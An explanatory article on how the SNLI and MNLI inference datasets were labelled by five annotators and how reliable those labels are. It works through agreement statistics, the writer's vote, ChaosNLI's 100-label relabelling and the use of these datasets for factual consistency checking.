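# SNLI and MNLI as tests of factual consistency checking: what five annotators' labels show

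## What are SNLI and MNLI, and where do the five labels come from?

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) and the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI, or MNLI) are collections of English sentence pairs, about a million in total. Each pair has a label for whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced SNLI in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Williams, Nangia and Bowman introduced MNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017, final version 2018). Roughly one pair in ten has labels from five people instead of one.

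Checking a summary against its source article requires the same kind of judgement about each sentence. Researchers therefore use SNLI and MNLI to train automatic checkers, and they can use the five labels to see how much people agree on that judgement.

### Inference and factual consistency

In natural language inference (NLI), a reader accepts one text, the premise, as true and decides whether a second text, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. Bowman and colleagues' instructions to their workers use the premise "Two dogs are running through a field." The hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment, because it is true if the premise is. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may be puppies and there may be a stick, but neither follows from the premise. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because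 the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

Definitions of entailment differ on how certain the reader has to be. *SemEval-2014 Task 1* (Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues, 2014) describes SICK, a smaller dataset that inspired SNLI, in which a pair counts as entailment only if the second sentence cannot be false when the first is true. Dagan and colleagues gave a looser definition in 2006. As NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011) restates it, a text entails a hypothesis if a human reader would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The example of the dogs meets only the looser standard, because a field can be under a roof. SNLI's instructions asked for captions that were "definitely" true or false, but also told workers to draw on what they knew about the world. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, describes the resulting labels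 as the intuitive judgements of non-experts who worked without an annotation manual.

A generated text is factually consistent if its source supports everything it states, whether or not the statements are true in the world. *TRUE* (2022), which compares automatic consistency metrics on 11 datasets, takes this strict view. It excludes opinions and chit-chat and checks every factual statement against the source alone, on the ground that what counts as true in the world depends on the judge's knowledge and beliefs.

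The two tasks correspond if the source is treated as the premise and the generated sentence as the hypothesis. In one example from *TRUE*, a news sentence reports that the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly had died at home in Missouri aged 92. A machine-written summary gave her age as 87, which is a contradiction. A summary saying that she died in Missouri would be an entailment. A summary that added the year of her death, 2016, would be correct, but it would be neutral and fail the test because the news sentence does not give the year.

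So a consistency check usually folds three labels into two. Several of the datasets in *TRUE* had three-way labels much like NLI's, and the conversion counted only "supported" or "entailed" as consistent. Anything the source refuted or didn't settle became inconsistent. A dispute over whether a label should be neutral or contradiction therefore doesn't affect the verdict on a summary, which depends only on whether the label is entailment.

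### How Bowman and colleagues made SNLI

The premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for some 30,000 photographs. Crowd workers had written these captions for an earlier project, and the captions describe what is in the picture fairly literally, unlike the captions people put on their own holiday photos. (About 4,000 pairs, all in the training set, use captions from a second source, VisualGenome.)

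Bowman and colleagues then showed each caption, without its photograph, to a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The worker wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses for that premise, so the three labels are almost equally common by design. About 2,500 workers took part. They could write what they liked, including bare noun phrases. The average hypothesis has 8.3 words, compared with 14.1 for the average premise.

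Workers did not see the photograph, so the label had to be recoverable from the text. They were given a caption partly so that they would naturally assume both sentences described the same picture. Without that assumption, two sentences about boats sinking in different oceans would not contradict each other, because they could be about different boats.

The result was 570,152 pairs, each with the label its writer intended. Bowman and colleagues sent about 10% of them to a validation round (56,951 pairs by the paper's table, 56,941 by its introduction). Workers saw these pairs in batches of five and chose one of the three labels for each, a format borrowed from SICK. Four workers labelled every pair. The team deleted random guesses found in an early batch and then restricted the task to about 30 trusted workers. If that group did most of the validation, its members gave several thousand labels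 each. Four of each validated pair's five labels therefore come from a much smaller pool of workers than the fifth, which is the writer's own.

The gold label, used as the correct answer in training and scoring, is the label that at least three of the five people chose. With three labels to choose from, five votes fail to produce a gold label only when they split two, two and one, which happened in about 2% of validated pairs. The files mark these pairs with "-" in place of a gold label, and Bowman and colleagues left them out of both training and evaluation.

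Three pairs from SNLI's development set show the range. E, N and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Five labels, writer's first | Gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | E E E E E | entailment |
| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | N N E N N | neutral |
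| A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella. | A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. | N N E C N | neutral |

The sentence pair about the woman with the umbrella received all three labels, and neutral won with three votes, the minimum needed. The votes are less divided for a consistency check, because four of the five annotators thought the first sentence did not support the second.

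### What MNLI changed

Photo captions leave out a good deal of ordinary language. Bowman named tense, timelines, opinions and beliefs as things that hardly occur in SNLI, and all of these are common in the articles and reports that people want summarised. Williams and colleagues kept the SNLI method and replaced the captions with sentences from ten genres of written and spoken American English:

- fiction, government documents, articles from the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides;
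- face-to-face conversations, fundraising letters, the report of the 9/11 Commission, non-fiction books from Oxford University Press, and short pieces on language from the periodical Verbatim.

MNLI's premises are longer than SNLI's, with an average of 22.3 words and a maximum of 401. Modal verbs such as "should" appear in 28% of MNLI's development pairs and verbs of belief such as "think" in 19%, while each appears in fewer than 1% of SNLI's.

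Williams and colleagues adapted the instructions to the genre, since a line from a telephone call doesn't describe a photograph. The non-fiction version asked workers to write one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event in the line, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. The researchers hired 387 workers through a different platform, Hybrid. To encourage care in the validation round, they labelled 1% of the pairs themselves and paid a one-dollar bonus whenever a worker's label matched theirs.

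Only the genres in the first line of the list above appear in the training set. The development and test sets cover all ten, with 2,000 pairs per genre in each. Half of each set is "matched", meaning it comes from the training genres, and the other half is "mismatched". This lets researchers test whether a model works on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Validation for MNLI worked as it had for SNLI. Each validated pair got four new labels, then a gold label if at least three of its five labels agreed and "-" if not. But Williams, Nangia and Bowman validated only the development and test sets, 40,000 of about 433,000 pairs. They also withhold the test labels, and they explain in *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus* that researchers who want a test score submit their model's answers through the competition site Kaggle. In practice, outsiders can study five votes per pair only on MNLI's 20,000 development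 pairs.

*OCNLI* (2020) used the same method for Chinese and *KLUE* (2021) used it for Korean, both with the writer's label plus four more.

### The writer's vote

In both SNLI and MNLI, the first of the five labels comes from the person who wrote the hypothesis. The writer started from a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the first label records what the writer intended. Writers may well have had details in mind that they didn't include in the sentence. The other four labels come from validators, who read the finished pair and chose a label for it.

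The majority rule counts all five votes equally, which gives the writer's label an advantage. The writer's label needs the support of only two validators to become the gold label, while any other label needs three. When the validators split evenly between the writer's label and one other, the writer's vote breaks the tie.

One example is an MNLI pair from the fiction genre, which *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reprints with its original labels. In the premise, a character sees "Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of dragon-hammered pistols", and the hypothesis is "He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols." The five labels are N E N N E, and the gold label is neutral. If the list keeps the order of the original files, with the writer's label first, the writer intended a neutral sentence and the validators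 split two against two. The paper prints three more SNLI and MNLI pairs with a three-to-two split, and on the same assumption the writer's label decided each of them. Four pairs chosen as illustrations can't show how often this happens, but whenever the writer is in the majority of a three-to-two split, the validators are evenly divided and the writer's label decides the result.

In the training sets, the writer's label is nearly always the only one. SNLI's development and test sets took 20,000 of its validated pairs, and the remaining 37,000 or so went into the training set of 550,152. The other 93% of the training set has a single label per pair. Potts (2020), one of SNLI's makers, gives an example in a course notebook. The premise is that a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane, the hypothesis is that the person is training the horse for a competition, and the only annotator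 label is "neutral". Potts also counts 785 SNLI training pairs marked "-" for lack of agreement, which is about 2% of the 37,000 and fits the rate among all validated pairs. MNLI's 392,702 training pairs have only one label each, so the absence of "-" among them doesn't show better agreement.

A model trained on either dataset learns mostly from the labels writers intended, and researchers score it against majority labels. The writer's label usually matches the majority's, but in about 9% of SNLI's validated pairs it did not become the gold label.

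### Why consistency checking draws on these datasets

One reason to train on SNLI and MNLI is their size. People have to read a whole article to judge a summary of it, so datasets of such judgements are small. The five summarisation datasets in *TRUE* range from 235 to 2,500 examples. SNLI and MNLI have hundreds of times as many pairs, though a caption is a poor substitute for an article.

Researchers were scoring summaries for factual consistency with models trained on SNLI and MNLI before 2020. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reports that in one such attempt, the models did not transfer well to the new task without further work. But *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes NLI models as widely used for assessing factual consistency, and *BiCon-Gate* (2026) uses entailment and contradiction scores to decide whether to accept a rewritten claim or keep the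 original. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), a model trained on MNLI checks statements that a language model has extracted from a text, using the original sentence as the premise.

The other reason is that both datasets publish the individual votes. Collections of consistency judgements are often published with only one verdict per text. In four of the five summarisation datasets just mentioned, that verdict comes from majority votes among three people, either on the whole summary or on each of its sentences. A checker that calls the sentence about Adrin's pistols supported is wrong by the gold label, but two of the five people gave the same answer. The individual votes let a researcher distinguish that error from one where all five people chose the gold label.

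Many people download the datasets from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, where the standard copies keep only one label per pair instead of all five votes. In the SNLI copy, -1 replaces the "-" mark, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SNLI*. The MNLI copy has 19,647 development pairs instead of 20,000, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference (MultiNLI)*, and the missing 353 match the share of pairs that never got a gold label. Researchers who want all five votes need the original files from Stanford and New York University.

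## How reliable is a label chosen by five people?

A second group of five people would probably choose the same gold label for most sentence pairs in SNLI and MNLI. The gold label is much less certain for the pairs where the original vote was three to two, which make up about one in six.

### The published figures

Bowman and colleagues and Williams and colleagues published the same agreement statistics for their datasets, and the two sets of figures are almost identical.

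| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which all five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Individual labels that match the gold label | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Individual labels that match the writer's label | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Pairs whose gold label is the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Pairs whose gold label is not the writer's label | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Pairs with no gold label | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Williams and colleagues concluded that MNLI's labels are about as reliable as SNLI's, even though its text is more varied. The share of individual labels that match the gold label varies little by genre, from 87.1% for Slate articles to 90.1% for fundraising letters and the 9/11 report.

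That 89% is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because each label helps to choose the gold label it is then compared with. A pair needs three matching votes out of five to get a gold label, so agreement can't fall below 60% for any pair that has one. The figure also doesn't account for chance, and three people picking labels at random would sometimes agree.

### Fleiss' kappa, worked by hand

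Fleiss' kappa corrects for luck. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, define it in terms of two annotators taken at random from those who labelled an item. If P is the share of such pairings that agree, and C is the share that would agree by chance, then

kappa = (P − C) / (1 − C).

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement at chance level gives 0.

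There are ten ways to pick two annotators out of five. If the labels split 4–1, the four who agree form six pairings, so P for that item is 0.6. The other splits work the same way:

| Split of the five labels | Pairings that agree, out of ten | P |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 3–2 | 3 + 1 | 0.4 |
| 3–1–1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| 2–2–1 | 1 + 1 | 0.2 |

Calculating kappa for a whole dataset requires knowing how common each split is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) report in *Beyond Correlation* that about 58% of pairs in MNLI's matched set are unanimous, 25% have four matching labels and 16% have three. If we treat the last group as 3–2 splits, the average P is (58 × 1.0 + 25 × 0.6 + 16 × 0.4) / 99, or 0.80. The divisor is 99 because the shares add up to 99%, probably since pairs without a gold label are missing.

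Fleiss' method estimates chance agreement from how often annotators used each label. The three labels are almost equally common here, so two people choosing at random would agree about a third of the time. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), which is 0.70. Elangovan and colleagues report the same figure from the full data. About 3% of pairs received all three labels, so some of the 16% are really 3–1–1 splits, but allowing for them changes kappa by less than 0.01.

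Bowman and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.70 for SNLI, computed over all its validated pairs. In a set of 10,000 SNLI pairs, Elangovan and colleagues found that annotators were unanimous on 55% and had a kappa of 0.68, so they disagreed slightly more on that set than on the corpus as a whole. By a common rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial" agreement, but the cut-offs are a matter of opinion. The raw agreement rate is more informative. Two annotators agree on about four pairs in five, compared with one in three if they were guessing.

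### Which labels people confuse

Bowman and colleagues report kappas for SNLI of 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Kappa for a single label measures agreement beyond chance on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a pair is an entailment. If a third of all labels are entailment, two people guessing at that rate would agree 56% of the time (both saying yes one time in nine, both saying no four times in nine). A kappa of 0.72 then means that two annotators agree on whether a pair is an entailment about 88% of the time. The same calculation gives about 90% for contradiction and 82% for neutral.

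These three figures are enough to work out which labels people confuse, because every disagreement involves exactly two labels. Out of 100 comparisons between two annotators, about 20 end in disagreement:

- in about 10, one person says entailment and the other neutral;
- in about 8, one says neutral and the other contradiction;
- in only 2 or so, one says entailment and the other contradiction.

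Only the 12 disagreements that involve entailment matter to a consistency check. Most of them are about whether the hypothesis follows from the premise or is merely compatible with it, which a checker also has to decide about a summary. Merging neutral and contradiction into one label therefore raises raw agreement from 80% to 88%, but it barely raises kappa, from 0.70 to 0.72, because people agree by chance more often when they have only two options.

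### The majority is more reliable than one vote

A kappa of 0.70 describes the reliability of single labels, but researchers score models against the majority of five. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) points out that papers often report the reliability of single labels when they use combined ones, and so understate how reliable their data are. In its example, WordSim-353, 13 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs on a scale from 1 to 10. A single rating has a reliability of 0.59, compared with 0.95 for the average of all 13.

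The Spearman-Brown formula predicts this gain for averages of numerical ratings. If r is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the average of k ratings is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.70 and five raters, the result is 0.92. But entailment, neutral and contradiction are not numbers that can be averaged, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes. For such data, they recommend repeating the labelling with new people and measuring how well the two sets of majority labels agree.

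Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, did something close to this for MNLI while measuring how well people do on a set of nine language tests. They hired five new workers for each of up to 500 randomly chosen test pairs and took the majority vote. It matched the gold label 92.0% of the time on the matched set and 92.8% on the mismatched set. Corrected for chance as before, this is a kappa of about 0.88 or 0.89. When the five new workers were unanimous, they matched the gold label 98.5% and 99.2% of the time, respectively.

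Each new worker had first practised on 20 examples from the development set and could check the official answers, which would have taught them some of the dataset's conventions. With 500 pairs, the sampling error is around two points either way. Still, the result suggests that a second group of five would overturn roughly one gold label in twelve.

### How often five votes miss the majority view

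Suppose a very large group of people would split 60 to 40 between two labels for a pair. A vote among five of them, picked at random, will go to the less popular label if three, four or all five come from the 40%. The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.230, 0.077 and 0.010, which add up to 0.317, so the five voters get the majority view wrong about 32% of the time.

The risk falls quickly as support for the leading label grows. The table leaves out the third label to keep the sums simple.

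| Support for the leading label | Five votes return the other label | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 32% | 9% | 34% | 58% |
| 70% | 16% | 17% | 39% | 44% |
| 80% | 6% | 33% | 42% | 26% |
| 90% | 1% | 59% | 33% | 8% |

In the bottom row, 59% of pairs are unanimous, which is close to the figure for MNLI. If every pair had 90% support for one label, annotators would occasionally disagree with the majority, perhaps through carelessness, but no pair would be especially contentious and only 8% would split 3–2. In MNLI's matched set, about 16% of pairs have a bare majority of three, twice as many, and fewer pairs than expected split 4–1. Disagreement must therefore be concentrated in certain pairs. Kappa can't measure this concentration because it averages over the whole dataset.

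A mixture of pairs with different levels of support fits much better. If seven pairs in ten had 95% support for one label and the other three had only 65%, then 58% of pairs would be unanimous, 25% would split 4–1 and 17% would split 3–2. The majority of five would be wrong on about 7% of pairs, and nearly all the errors would be among the pairs with 65% support. A unanimous gold label would almost never be wrong, one with four votes would be wrong 6% of the time, and one with three votes 32%. When Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of a set of real pairs with a three-vote majority, the majority label changed in 32% of the MNLI pairs and 25% of the SNLI pairs.

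A mixture in which three-quarters of the pairs have 94% support and one-quarter have 60% would give almost the same splits, so the numbers in the earlier mixture are not measurements.

### Why the votes are not independent

These sums assume that the five voters are a random sample and decide separately. In SNLI and MNLI neither is quite true.

The writer's vote is the clearest exception, because it records what the writer intended, not a reader's opinion. If the writer of the pair with 60% support intended the more popular label, only two of the four validators need to agree with it, and the gold label is wrong 18% of the time instead of 32%. If the writer intended the less popular one, the gold label is wrong 52% of the time. The writer's label also matches the gold label more often than the average label does (91.2% against 89.0% in SNLI, 92.6% against 88.7% in MNLI), as one would expect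 if most writers succeed in writing sentences with an obvious label.

Four different people checked each validated SNLI pair, but they all came from the same pool of about 30 trusted workers. If several of these workers tend to accept a likely conclusion as an entailment, their habit affects thousands of gold labels, and more votes from the same pool would not correct it. The majority label then reflects the pool's judgment, which may differ from that of readers in general. Bowman and colleagues thought their kappa was probably too low, because their pool of annotators was large and some people did far more of the work than others. Shared habits in a small group of validators would raise it. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

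The bonus for matching the researchers' labels gave MNLI's validators a reason to choose the same labels as one another. It rewarded careful reading, but it also rewarded workers who set aside their own reading of a sentence and correctly guessed the researchers' label. Williams and colleagues didn't run a group without the bonus, so its effect on agreement is unknown.

The pairs are not independent either, because a few people wrote many of them. In 402,517 MNLI pairs by 380 writers, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that the most productive had written 9.6%. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, with and without a code identifying each pair's writer. The code raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%, so knowing the writer helps a little in guessing the label. Because of this dependence, 10,000 MNLI pairs hold somewhat less information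 about people's judgements than 10,000 pairs each written by a different person would.

### What five votes can and cannot establish

Five votes are usually enough to identify the label that most people would choose, and the split gives a fair idea of how far to trust it. But they give a very imprecise estimate of what share of people would choose it. If the votes were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for that share would run from 48% to 100% after a 5–0 vote, 28% to 99% after a 4–1 vote, and 15% to 95% after a 3–2 vote.

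This matters most for 4–1 pairs, because the odd vote can reflect real disagreement rather than a slip. In the mixture of pairs with 95% and 65% support, 43% of the 4–1 splits come from the pairs with 65% support. A reader can't tell from a 4–1 split alone whether one person in twenty disagrees or about one in three. Testing whether a checker's confidence matches the share of people who choose each label requires more votes per pair than these datasets have.

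How many more annotators are needed depends on the purpose. For a label with 60% support, the typical error in the estimated share is 22 percentage points with five votes, 11 with 20 and 5 with 100. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that estimates of how sharply groups of annotators divide on matters of opinion improve only marginally beyond 20 annotators per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) studied how many ratings it takes to show reliably that one model is better than another. They simulated ratings modelled on real datasets, including two in which five people judged how offensive or toxic each text was. For many common measures, even five to ten responses per item were too few. With a fixed total number of responses, it was often better to label fewer items and collect as many as 100 responses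 for each.

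## What do fifty or a hundred annotators show that five do not?

With fifty or a hundred labels for a sentence pair, researchers can tell whether a minority label reflects a few mistakes or the view of a sizeable group. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected 50 ratings per pair and found a substantial group with a second opinion in about a fifth of the pairs. Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of about 3,100 pairs on which the original vote had been close, and the majority label changed in more than a quarter of them.

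### One opinion or two

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski sampled 100 pairs from each of five inference datasets' training sets, including those of SNLI and MNLI, with no sentence longer than 20 words. Fifty workers on Mechanical Turk rated each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" (left) to "definitely true" (right). The midpoint was for hypotheses that the premise neither supports nor rules out. The instructions give an example in which the premise describes a woman on a beach with her feet in the water. "The woman is outside" belongs at the right end, "The woman is in her living room" at the left end, and "The woman has brown hair" in the middle.

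The researchers then discarded the ratings of 14 workers who rarely agreed with anyone else and of 37 who had given too few usable answers. They also dropped pairs with fewer than 15 remaining ratings. This left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Some people use the ends of a slider more than others, so the researchers rescaled each worker's ratings to have the same average and spread.

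If a pair has one true answer and people miss it at random, their ratings should form a single bell curve around that answer. A difficult pair would give a wider curve, but still one peak. If people hold two different opinions, there should be two peaks. But a mixture of several bell curves can fit almost any set of ratings better than one curve can, so a better fit is only weak evidence that people hold different opinions.

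To check whether a second peak in the ratings had arisen by chance, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings for each pair. They fitted a single curve and a mixture of curves to the remaining ratings, then compared how well each predicted the ten. The fitting procedure chose how many curves the mixture contained, and could choose just one. A second peak would reappear in the ten ratings if it came from a real second group of annotators. If it had arisen by chance, it would not reappear, and the mixture would predict those ratings worse than the single curve did.

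For most pairs, a single curve predicted the ratings as well as a mixture of curves did, so one opinion was enough to explain the ratings. Where the two differed, the mixture nearly always did better. In 20% of pairs, a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings, but pairs with three sizeable groups were rare. In one divided pair, people disagreed about whether "swatting" something necessarily means hitting it forcefully.

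The 20% figure covers all five datasets together, some of which contain hypotheses generated from templates, although Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found similar amounts of variation in each. The test also assumes that noise follows a bell curve. Ratings from careless workers who put the slider anywhere would form a broad second group, which would reappear in the held-out ratings. Removing the 14 outlying workers reduces this risk. The examples plotted in the paper have two distinct peaks, which random clicking would not produce.

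The ratings can also be used to check the training labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski divided the slider into thirds, one for each label, and took the most common label for each pair. This label matched the published one for 79% of the SNLI pairs and 71% of the MNLI pairs. Nangia and Bowman's five workers had matched 92% of MNLI's gold labels, but those were majority labels from the test set. Nearly all training labels come from the writer alone. The change from three buttons to a slider probably also lowered the match.

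### More context did not bring agreement

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether people disagree because a single sentence leaves out details, which each reader fills in differently. If so, a long source document should cause fewer disputes than a caption. They took sentences from Wikipedia and made each hypothesis by replacing one word with a related word, such as a more general term or an opposite. People then judged the substitution with different amounts of context: the two words alone, the two sentences, or a whole paragraph as the premise and a sentence as the hypothesis.

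| What people saw | Variance of their ratings | Advantage of the mixture on held-out ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| A paragraph and a sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

People disagreed more when they had more context. When they saw only the words "boating" and "picnicking", they generally agreed that one may or may not involve the other. But when they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, they split into a larger group whose judgments were near contradiction and a smaller group whose judgments were near neutral.

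Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory. A paragraph takes more effort to read, and people under a heavier cognitive load give more scattered ratings even if they all understand the text the same way. The last column of the table helps separate this scatter from real division, because scattered errors widen a curve without adding a second peak. Both measures rose between words and sentences, so real division probably increased. Between sentences and paragraphs, only the variance rose significantly, which is what tiredness or inattention would cause. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect a longer source to settle disputes, and only weak evidence that paragraphs create new ones.

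Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) added a different kind of context in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. SNLI's premises are photo captions, so the researchers could replace a caption with its photograph. For 225 pairs with the gold label neutral, five people judged each hypothesis against the caption and later against the photograph. Disagreement fell in 63 pairs and rose in 85, and average disagreement hardly changed. One caption was "A man, a gun, and a dog", and the hypothesis was "A hunter is posing with his dog." All five people chose neutral from the caption. When the same people saw the photograph, two chose neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting rather than posing, and one chose entailment.

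### A hundred labels for the closest votes

Nie and colleagues kept the usual three labels. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs and 1,599 MNLI pairs from the development sets. In all of these pairs, exactly three of the original five annotators had chosen the gold label. (A further part of ChaosNLI covers a different task.)

Nie and colleagues were measuring disagreement, so they could not use it to spot careless workers, as researchers usually do. Instead, they collected easy pairs on which more than 95% of 50 people had agreed. Applicants had to label five of these without a mistake, and 40% failed. Those who passed practised on another 10 to 12. After that, about one pair in ten was a hidden check, and the system blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% or who got four in a row wrong. The practice round and the hidden checks removed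 14% of workers.

The new majority label differed from the old one in 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. The table shows two SNLI examples, with shortened premises, and the MNLI pair about Adrin's pistols.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Five old labels | Hundred new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person glides at sunrise, attached to a huge parachute. | The person is falling to safety with the parachute. | 3 E, 2 N | 50 E, 50 N |
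| A woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. | A woman is listening to music. | 3 E, 2 N | 7 E, 93 N |
| Someone sees Adrin cocking a pair of pistols. | He had spotted Adrin preparing to fire his pistols. | 2 E, 3 N | 94 E, 5 N, 1 C |

The first two pairs had the same original vote, but the new annotators split evenly on one and agreed almost unanimously on the other. On the third pair, nearly all of them chose the label that had lost the original vote.

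Some of the 100 labels are mistakes. Workers who had passed the screening still got about 8% of the easy checks wrong, so all seven votes for entailment in the headphones example could be slips, but the 50 votes on each side of the parachute example could not all be. Zhou, Nie and Bansal (2021), in *Distributed NLI*, examined 100 of ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs by hand. Only four pairs had more than 10 mistaken labels out of 100, and none had more than 16.

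To test whether the results would repeat, Nie and colleagues had a separate group of annotators give another 100 labels to each of 200 SNLI pairs and 200 MNLI pairs. The second group's majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI pairs and 86% of the MNLI pairs, but matched the original gold label on only 77.5% and 66%. The two groups' label distributions were also similar, with an average Jensen-Shannon distance (where 0 means identical) of 0.06 for SNLI and 0.07 for MNLI, roughly what sampling error alone would produce. When a pair is close to a tie, though, another 100 people could still produce a different majority.

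With the new annotators' labels, the share of MNLI pairs with an entailment majority rose from 32% to 46%, while the share of SNLI pairs fell from 32% to 28%. Nie and colleagues suspect that the rise is related to MNLI's mix of genres, but they leave the question open. In a consistency check, many MNLI hypotheses therefore count as unsupported under the gold label even though most new annotators thought they were supported.

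### Entropy as a measure of division

Researchers often summarise how divided people are on a pair with a single number, the entropy of the label distribution. If p is the share of annotators who chose a label, then

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the labels that at least one person chose. Entropy is 0 when everyone agrees, 1 when people split evenly between two labels, and 1.585 when they split evenly among three. The parachute example has an entropy of 1 and the headphones example 0.37. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, prints a ChaosNLI pair that comes close to the maximum. The premise is that tourist information offices can be very helpful, and the hypothesis is that some of them are very unhelpful. Of the 100 annotators, 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction, for an entropy of 1.51.

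Entropy doesn't show which labels people chose. An even split between neutral and contradiction has the same entropy as an even split between entailment and neutral, but only the second matters for a consistency check.

Five votes are too few to estimate entropy well. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, drew small random samples from the 100 labels ChaosNLI has for each pair and compared their entropy with that of the full set. The correlation was 0.44 with three labels per pair, 0.74 with ten and 0.85 with twenty. The share of people who choose the most common label stabilizes with fewer labels, because entropy also depends on how many people choose each of the other labels.

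### What ChaosNLI's selection leaves out

The rates of 25% and 32% apply only to pairs with a bare majority of three, which make up about 15% of SNLI's development set and 16% of MNLI's matched development set. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets. These figures are minimums, because Nie and colleagues did not relabel the pairs with four or five matching votes, and some of those labels would presumably change too.

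Patterns within ChaosNLI may not hold outside it either. Choi found that people disagreed more when the hypothesis contained words such as "no", "most" or "only", which affect what follows from a sentence. Of two ChaosNLI pairs, one with such a word and one without, the first is more likely to have the higher entropy, by 28 percentage points. In a follow-up, *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026), Choi looked for the same pattern in the original five votes across the full development sets and did not find it. Annotators agreed very slightly more on pairs with these words, but the difference was too small to matter under the threshold Choi had set in advance.

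### Are unanimous pairs safe?

More than half of the pairs in SNLI and MNLI have five matching votes, and there is much less evidence about them. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 unanimous SNLI pairs. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. If annotators use only two labels for a pair, 0.31 corresponds to a split of about 94 to 6 and 0.80 to about 76 to 24. Screened workers got about 8% of easy checks wrong, so careless mistakes could account for most of the disagreement on the unanimous pairs. But 0.31 is an average, and people may still be divided on a few of these pairs.

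For *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) built a dataset, LiveNLI, with at least ten new annotations and written explanations for each of 122 MNLI pairs. They included 12 pairs whose original labels were unanimous to catch workers who were not paying attention. The original label remained the most popular on all 12, but support for it varied widely, and people who chose other labels gave sensible reasons.

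In one of the 12, the premise is that a museum is exhibiting the wax models for some statues of river gods. The hypothesis is "Thousands of people come to see the wax models." All five original annotators chose neutral. In LiveNLI, neutral received 73% of the vote, entailment 23% and contradiction 4%. One person who chose entailment argued that museums generally attract many visitors.

The wording of the task probably explains part of the difference between the original vote and the new one. Jiang and colleagues asked whether the statement was "most likely to be true", while MNLI's writers had aimed for sentences that were definitely correct. A busy museum is likely but not certain. Still, the votes could have differed this way even with the same wording. If 73% of people favour neutral, five people picked at random will all choose it about one time in five.

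Twelve pairs are also too few to show that unanimous labels are always right. If 20% of unanimous labels were wrong, a sample of 12 would still contain no errors about 7% of the time. The safest reading is that a unanimous vote usually matches the majority view but does not show that nearly everyone shares it.

The 2026 relabelling by Riedler and colleagues is a rougher check because not all of their 225 neutral pairs were unanimous to begin with. With the caption as the premise, their five annotators were unanimous on 105 pairs, split 4–1 on 68 and split 3–2 on 39. The majority label changed from neutral to entailment on 31 pairs. They deliberately included many pairs whose label changes when the photograph replaces the caption, so disagreement and label changes may be more common in this sample than among neutral pairs in general.

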